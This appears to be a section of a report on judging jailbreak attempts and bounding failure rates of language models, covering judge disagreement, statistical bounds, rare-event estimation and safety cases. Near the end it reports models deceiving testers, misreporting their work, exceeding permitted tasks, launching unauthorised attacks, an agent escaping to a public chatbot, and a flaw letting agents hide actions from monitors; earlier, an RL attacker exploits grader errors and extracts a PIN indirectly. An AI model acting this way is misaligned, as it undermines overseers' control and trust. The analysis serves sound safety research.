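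An attacker trained by reinforcement learning will learn to exploit the grader's errors, since it earns the same reward for fooling the grader as for breaking the model. Wallace and colleagues give an example from training OpenAI's attackers. The defender was told never to output emojis, symbols or pictograms, and a program checked its replies. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the program counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. If the defender trains on such an attack, it may learn to avoid Chinese whenever it sees a rule about emojis.

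### Filters, panels and human review

OpenAI scores jailbreaks with a rubric that measures how close the reply comes to a maximally harmful answer. Besides checking that attacks follow the rules, it applies two filters to these jailbreaks. The first rejects attacks in which the user supplies the forbidden content and asks only for a translation or similar change, because the user would learn nothing new. The second rejects attacks that don't look like plausible conversations, so it can also reject real attacks such as optimised strings.

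Developers can also use several judges. If three judges each had the error rates in the worked example and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would miss 2.8% of failures and wrongly flag 0.1% of safe replies. Requiring all three to flag a reply would nearly eliminate false alarms but raise misses to 27%. A developer who wants a clean training set may therefore choose a different voting rule from one who wants to know how many failures remain.

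Real judges' mistakes are correlated. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when all the other judges were wrong about a reply, the remaining one was usually wrong too, and on some requests nearly all the judges agreed on an answer that people rejected. Elsewhere, judges disagree widely. The five judges on Franco's panel called between 20.0% and 66.5% of the same 6,840 attempts harmful, and *MultiBreak* (2026) found that two recent judges gave success rates about 30% apart on the same replies from two models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between judges, so it reports its results under several of them, which at least shows readers when an improvement depends on the choice of judge.

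A panel that re-examines only flagged replies, as Franco's does, can remove false alarms but can't find the failures the judge missed. Human review has the same gap if people see only flagged replies. In the worked example, the judge passes about 962 replies, two of which are harmful, so a reviewer would have to read about 480 of them for each failure found. But of these checks, only reading a random sample of the passed replies could reveal a kind of failure that every automated judge misses. This sampling would be most useful late in the cycle, when training has already removed the failures that the judges can detect.

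### When people disagree

So far "real failure" has meant whatever people label a failure, but people don't always agree. Two FAR.AI annotators independently labelled a fifth of the 600 attempts, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect. This implies that they gave the same label roughly 90% of the time, about as often as the automated judge matched the final labels. A judge that imitates people can hardly do much better.

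Some disagreement is about which requests a model should refuse. One older test set treats a question about getting high from cannabis edibles as forbidden, but Souly and colleagues point out that edibles are legal in many places and that GPT-4 readily answered the question. FAR.AI had two experts rate each of its more technical requests, and their ratings differed somewhat in chemistry and explosives, where the same procedure may have an industrial use.

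Researchers also disagree about what makes a reply harmful. Under HarmBench's criteria, malicious code counts as a failure even if it contains errors, provided the model clearly tried to write it. StrongREJECT gives such a reply a low score if it wouldn't help anyone. Either standard can be reasonable, depending on the purpose. Someone estimating the damage a model could do today should care whether the code works, whereas a developer choosing what to train on should probably count the attempt, because the next model may comply just as readily and write better code. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) divides safety into six criteria instead of using a single scale from safe to unsafe, and finds that disagreement between LLM judges varies across criteria and categories of harm.

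A developer can decide such questions itself, in a written policy with worked examples for the judge. This makes the results consistent from round to round, which the cycle needs. But a user who disagrees with the policy would still see some of the repairs as damage.

### What a program can check

The best answer to these doubts is to test properties that can be checked without an opinion. In OpenAI's simpler tasks, the defender must keep a PIN secret, replace text according to a fixed pattern, or put information into a set format. A program can check each of these and, unlike a language model, returns the same result every time.

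But the program checks only what its author wrote down, as the Chinese example shows. A search for the PIN in the reply can also miss a leak. GPT-Red learned to find a four-digit PIN by narrowing down the possibilities over a series of queries. Fourteen truthful yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any four-digit number, and none of them has to include any of its digits. A better rule would forbid any reply that depends on the PIN, but a program can't check that by reading a single reply.

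Programs can check much of what matters in prompt injection, where the attacker usually wants a specific action, such as sending a file to an outside address. They can check much less of a policy on what a chatbot may say. Franco's list of harms has 55 subcategories, and a program with a store of protected text could partly check perhaps four of them: leaks of personal data, training data and proprietary data, and word-for-word copying of copyrighted work. For most of the others, including hate speech, self-harm, medical advice and psychological manipulation, someone has to read the reply and decide whether it is harmful.

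## What can be claimed when no more failures are found

Unlike counterexample-guided repair, which ends with a proof that covers every input in the specification, red-teaming leaves developers with a list of attempts that didn't work. The value of that list depends mainly on how the red team chose its attempts.

### A clean test on random prompts

Suppose a developer draws n prompts at random from those its users send, runs the model once on each, and finds no failures. If the model fails on a random prompt with probability p, the chance of such a clean test is:

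> (1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−pn)

The right-hand side equals 5% when pn is ln 20, or about 3. If p were larger than 3/n, fewer than one in 20 tests of n prompts would produce no failures, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For 10,000 prompts, the bound is 0.03%.

An upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate still allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion similar prompts. To get the bound below one failure in a billion, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure, which is more than the billion prompts whose failures it wants to predict.

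The draws also have to be independent. If the 10,000 prompts are 100 ideas with 100 rewordings each, and all the rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the test amounts to 100 draws and the bound is 3%. The bound also loosens, from 3/n to 4/n, if the judge misses a quarter of failures at random.

### Attackers and repeated attempts

The failure rate p is an average over prompts, weighted by how often each one turns up:

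> p = sum over all prompts x of D(x) × (probability that the model fails on x)

D(x) is the probability that a test draw is prompt x, and p is the model's failure rate under D. An attacker replaces D with a distribution that favours prompts on which the model fails. If no prompt is more than c times as common among attackers as in the test, their success rate is at most c × p. With c = 1,000, a bound of 0.03% on p becomes a bound of 30% on the attackers' success rate. For a jailbreak that ordinary users would practically never type, c can be in the billions, which pushes the bound above 100% and makes it uninformative. A verifier's proof doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't depend on D.

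A red team's attempts resemble an attacker's more closely than random user prompts do. But the 3/n bound doesn't apply to the red team's attempts, because its members learn from one another's attempts and future attackers will try different ones.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of stronger prompt injections still work on GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker would have a 32% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 98% chance in 100. Even at 0.03%, an attacker with 10,000 attempts would have a 95% chance. A developer with 10,000 clean tests therefore can't rule out a failure in the next 10,000.

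Real attempts are not independent, which can help the attacker or the defender. If 3.8% of attacks always work and the rest never do, repeating one attack 100 times is no better than trying it once, while trying 100 different attacks still gives a 98% chance of at least one success. An attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 100 attempts.

### A bound for models fitted to their tests

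In a repair loop, engineers change the model to fit the inputs they have collected, so they can't simply treat those inputs as a clean test. For some simple models, a theorem still lets them draw conclusions from those inputs. Boetius and colleagues describe each repair step as a scenario problem, in which a finite list of inputs stands in for the infinitely many in the specification. Campi and Garatti proved in 2008 how far the solution to such a problem can be trusted if the inputs are independent random draws and the problem is convex. Convexity means, roughly, that the function being minimized is bowl-shaped and the midpoint between two acceptable settings of the weights is also acceptable.

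For N random inputs and d adjustable weights, let V be the share of all inputs on which the repaired model fails, weighted by how often they turn up. Then:

> probability that V > ε ≤ sum over i from 0 to d − 1 of C(N, i) × ε^i × (1 − ε)^(N − i)

With one weight, the sum is (1 − ε)^N, the same formula as for a clean test, even though the repair used all N inputs. For example, if the network θ − x is repaired using 100 random inputs between 0 and 1, θ rises to the largest of them, and only inputs above θ still fail. The probability that all 100 inputs fall below 0.97 is 4.8%, so with about 95% confidence at most 3% of inputs still fail. The rigged counterexamples in the earlier example left half of all inputs failing after 1,000 rounds.

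In a convex problem with d weights, at most d of the constraints determine the solution, and removing any of the others would not change it. If the repaired model fails on one more randomly drawn input, adding that input to the list would change the solution, so it must be one of the at most d determining constraints among the N + 1. Since all N + 1 inputs came from the same random process, the chance of this is at most d/(N + 1). Getting the average failure rate down to ε therefore takes about d/ε inputs.

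For a model with seven billion weights and a tolerated failure rate of 0.1%, the theorem requires seven trillion prompts. Even the 50-vector patch that Arif and colleagues trained, which has 0.2 million numbers, would need 200 million prompts. The theorem wouldn't apply anyway. A deep network is not convex in its weights, so there is no guarantee that only d constraints matter. Fine-tuning also doesn't strictly satisfy the constraints, and a red team picks prompts because the current model fails on them rather than drawing them at random.

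The theorem can't guarantee that repaired language models will do well on new data, but this doesn't show that they fail often. Large networks routinely do well on new data despite having more weights than training examples.

### Forecasting from failed attempts

A failed attempt can reveal more than the fact that it failed. A prompt that drew a refusal might draw a harmful reply once in a thousand tries or once in a billion, and developers can often measure which. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the prompt's elicitation probability. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure when each is run once is:

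> 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A thousand prompts at 0.1% each give 63%, so the total risk can be high even if no single prompt is a dependable jailbreak.

Much of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a small test may not include any of those. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate. They give each test prompt a score ψ = −log(−log p), take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line:

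> log(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line predicts elicitation probabilities for rarer prompts, so a developer could anticipate failures before any test prompt had elicited one. Suppose the top 1 in 100 prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−6, and the top 1 in 1,000 at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten in rarity. The forecast is then 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for the top 1 in 10,000 and 1.7% for the top 1 in 100,000.

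The main tests used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, sent to versions of Claude 3 and 3.5. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, the method forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

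The average error was a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Many of the true probabilities were tiny, though, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out every other way of saying the same thing. In a smaller test with complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts were right about when some prompt would work more than half the time.

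Jones and colleagues assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. They also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000. Their method can also miss a backdoor. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the ten highest scores come from prompts on which the model behaves normally, and the line drawn through them may not show anything unusual.

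### Estimating probabilities without seeing a failure

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion from 65,536 runs of a model. A test of that size that finds no failures gives an upper bound of about 0.005%, which is higher than every probability they wanted to estimate. They used three very small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and the rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely next one. To get the true probabilities, they ran each model 4.3 billion times on each of eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish tokens.

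One of their approaches is importance sampling. It draws inputs from a distribution A in which the rare event is more common and then corrects for having done so:

> p = average over x drawn from A of D(x)/A(x) × (1 if the event occurs on x, otherwise 0)

Suppose that one word always causes a failure, that nothing else does, and that it appears in one prompt in a million. If half the prompts drawn from A contain the word, half the draws fail, but each failure has a weight of two in a million, so the estimate is one in a million. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can supply A, as long as one can compute the ratio D(x)/A(x). This would turn a list of discovered failures into an estimate of how common they are. With real users, however, nobody knows D(x) exactly, and if the search finds no failures, the estimate is zero.

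Their other approach avoids the search. It splits the model's last internal vector into two uncorrelated parts, one of which lies in a direction that matters for the chosen token. It then combines each first part with every second part:

> estimate = (number of pairs (i, j) for which aᵢ + bⱼ would produce the token) / n²

The 65,536 runs yield 4.3 billion artificial vectors this way, some of which may produce the token even if no real run did. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumption that the two parts vary independently, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

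Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both approaches beat a constant guess. Wu and Hilton still see more promise in methods that don't search. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A red team faces a similar problem with a hidden trigger. If developers could estimate the probability of a bad output without finding the trigger, they could also train the model to lower that estimate.

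The comparison depends on how one scores the errors. Wu and Hilton gave an estimate q of a true probability p a penalty of p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Because some methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer would not have those probabilities in practice.

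Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also propose a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If each step has a probability of one in ten given the step before, nine steps reach one in a billion. When the score penalized both errors about equally, this method did better than Wu and Hilton's vector-splitting on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized much more, vector-splitting could do better because it tends to overestimate, which is probably the preferable error for a safety claim.

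Both studies examine single tokens produced by tiny models from random inputs with known probabilities. A harmful answer from a commercial chatbot is a long text, and nobody can specify the probability of the prompt that produced it.

### Using the same test twice

A 3/n bound assumes that the developer settled on the model before drawing the test prompts. Wu and Hilton took a similar precaution by finalising their methods before running them on four of the eight kinds of input. In the red-team-and-retrain cycle, developers train on the failures a test finds and then often run the same test again. A model that had memorised good answers to all 10,000 prompts would show no failures, however badly it did on other prompts.

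Choosing among models, as Skye and Eam's repair agent did, is a milder form of reuse. Suppose 20 candidates each fail on 0.3% of prompts, and the developer tests them all on the same 1,000 prompts. Each has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so if the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one candidate shows none. Correcting for k candidates means replacing ln 20 with ln(20k), which for 20 candidates changes 3/n to about 6/n.

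That correction is small, but it works only if nobody used the test prompts to make the candidates. If training did use them, the developer has to count every model that training could have produced. Seven billion weights of 16 bits each have 2^(112 billion) possible settings, so the bound becomes about 78 billion divided by n. As with the scenario theorem, the test would need more prompts than the model has weights to bring the bound below 1.

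Reusing failures is still a sensible way to improve a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that existing tests had not caught, which appeared when staff used a new long-running model internally. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and reports that improving the model on these tests also made it behave more safely in actual use.

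### What developers offer instead of a proof

Since none of these methods can certify a language model, developers have begun to borrow the safety case from other industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A test that finds no failures, a forecast, or a proof about one component can be evidence, but the developer still has to argue that the evidence is enough for the intended use.

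In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment.

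According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If a later discovery, such as a new security hole, could invalidate the argument, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run. A verifier's proof about a fixed network needs no such plan, because no later search can find a counterexample to it. The people with the veto all work for OpenAI, so it matters who else can check the evidence. The guidelines call for internal oversight bodies, such as the company's Safety and Security Committee, to see the safety case, and for auditors to have enough access to verify it.

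On the same day, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less inclined than its predecessor to slack off on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

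This is good evidence that a developer will hold back a commercially valuable model when its tests go badly. It is weaker evidence about models whose tests go well, because a developer can only respond to failures that somebody has found.

Outside testers widen that search. The UK AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra before its public release and found that it carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which went through fewer tests. That zero doesn't prove that the true rate is zero, since 100 clean runs, for example, would still be consistent with a rate of 3%. The institute ran its tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the models may have behaved differently because they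 recognised a simulation.

With monitoring, a developer only has to claim that someone will notice failures in time, not that the model won't fail. A 0.03% bound allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion prompts. If a monitor caught 99% of failures of every kind, up to 3,000 would go unnoticed. This estimate is too optimistic if the model's worst failures are also the hardest to see. A failure can also continue after someone notices it. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot during training. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours before it stopped.

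OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before resuming training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By 18 November, OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of use, that frontier training should run without live internet access, and that several layers of protection should keep any single failure from causing harm.

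But the layers can fail together. METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety groups, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One of them could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told both groups it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes.
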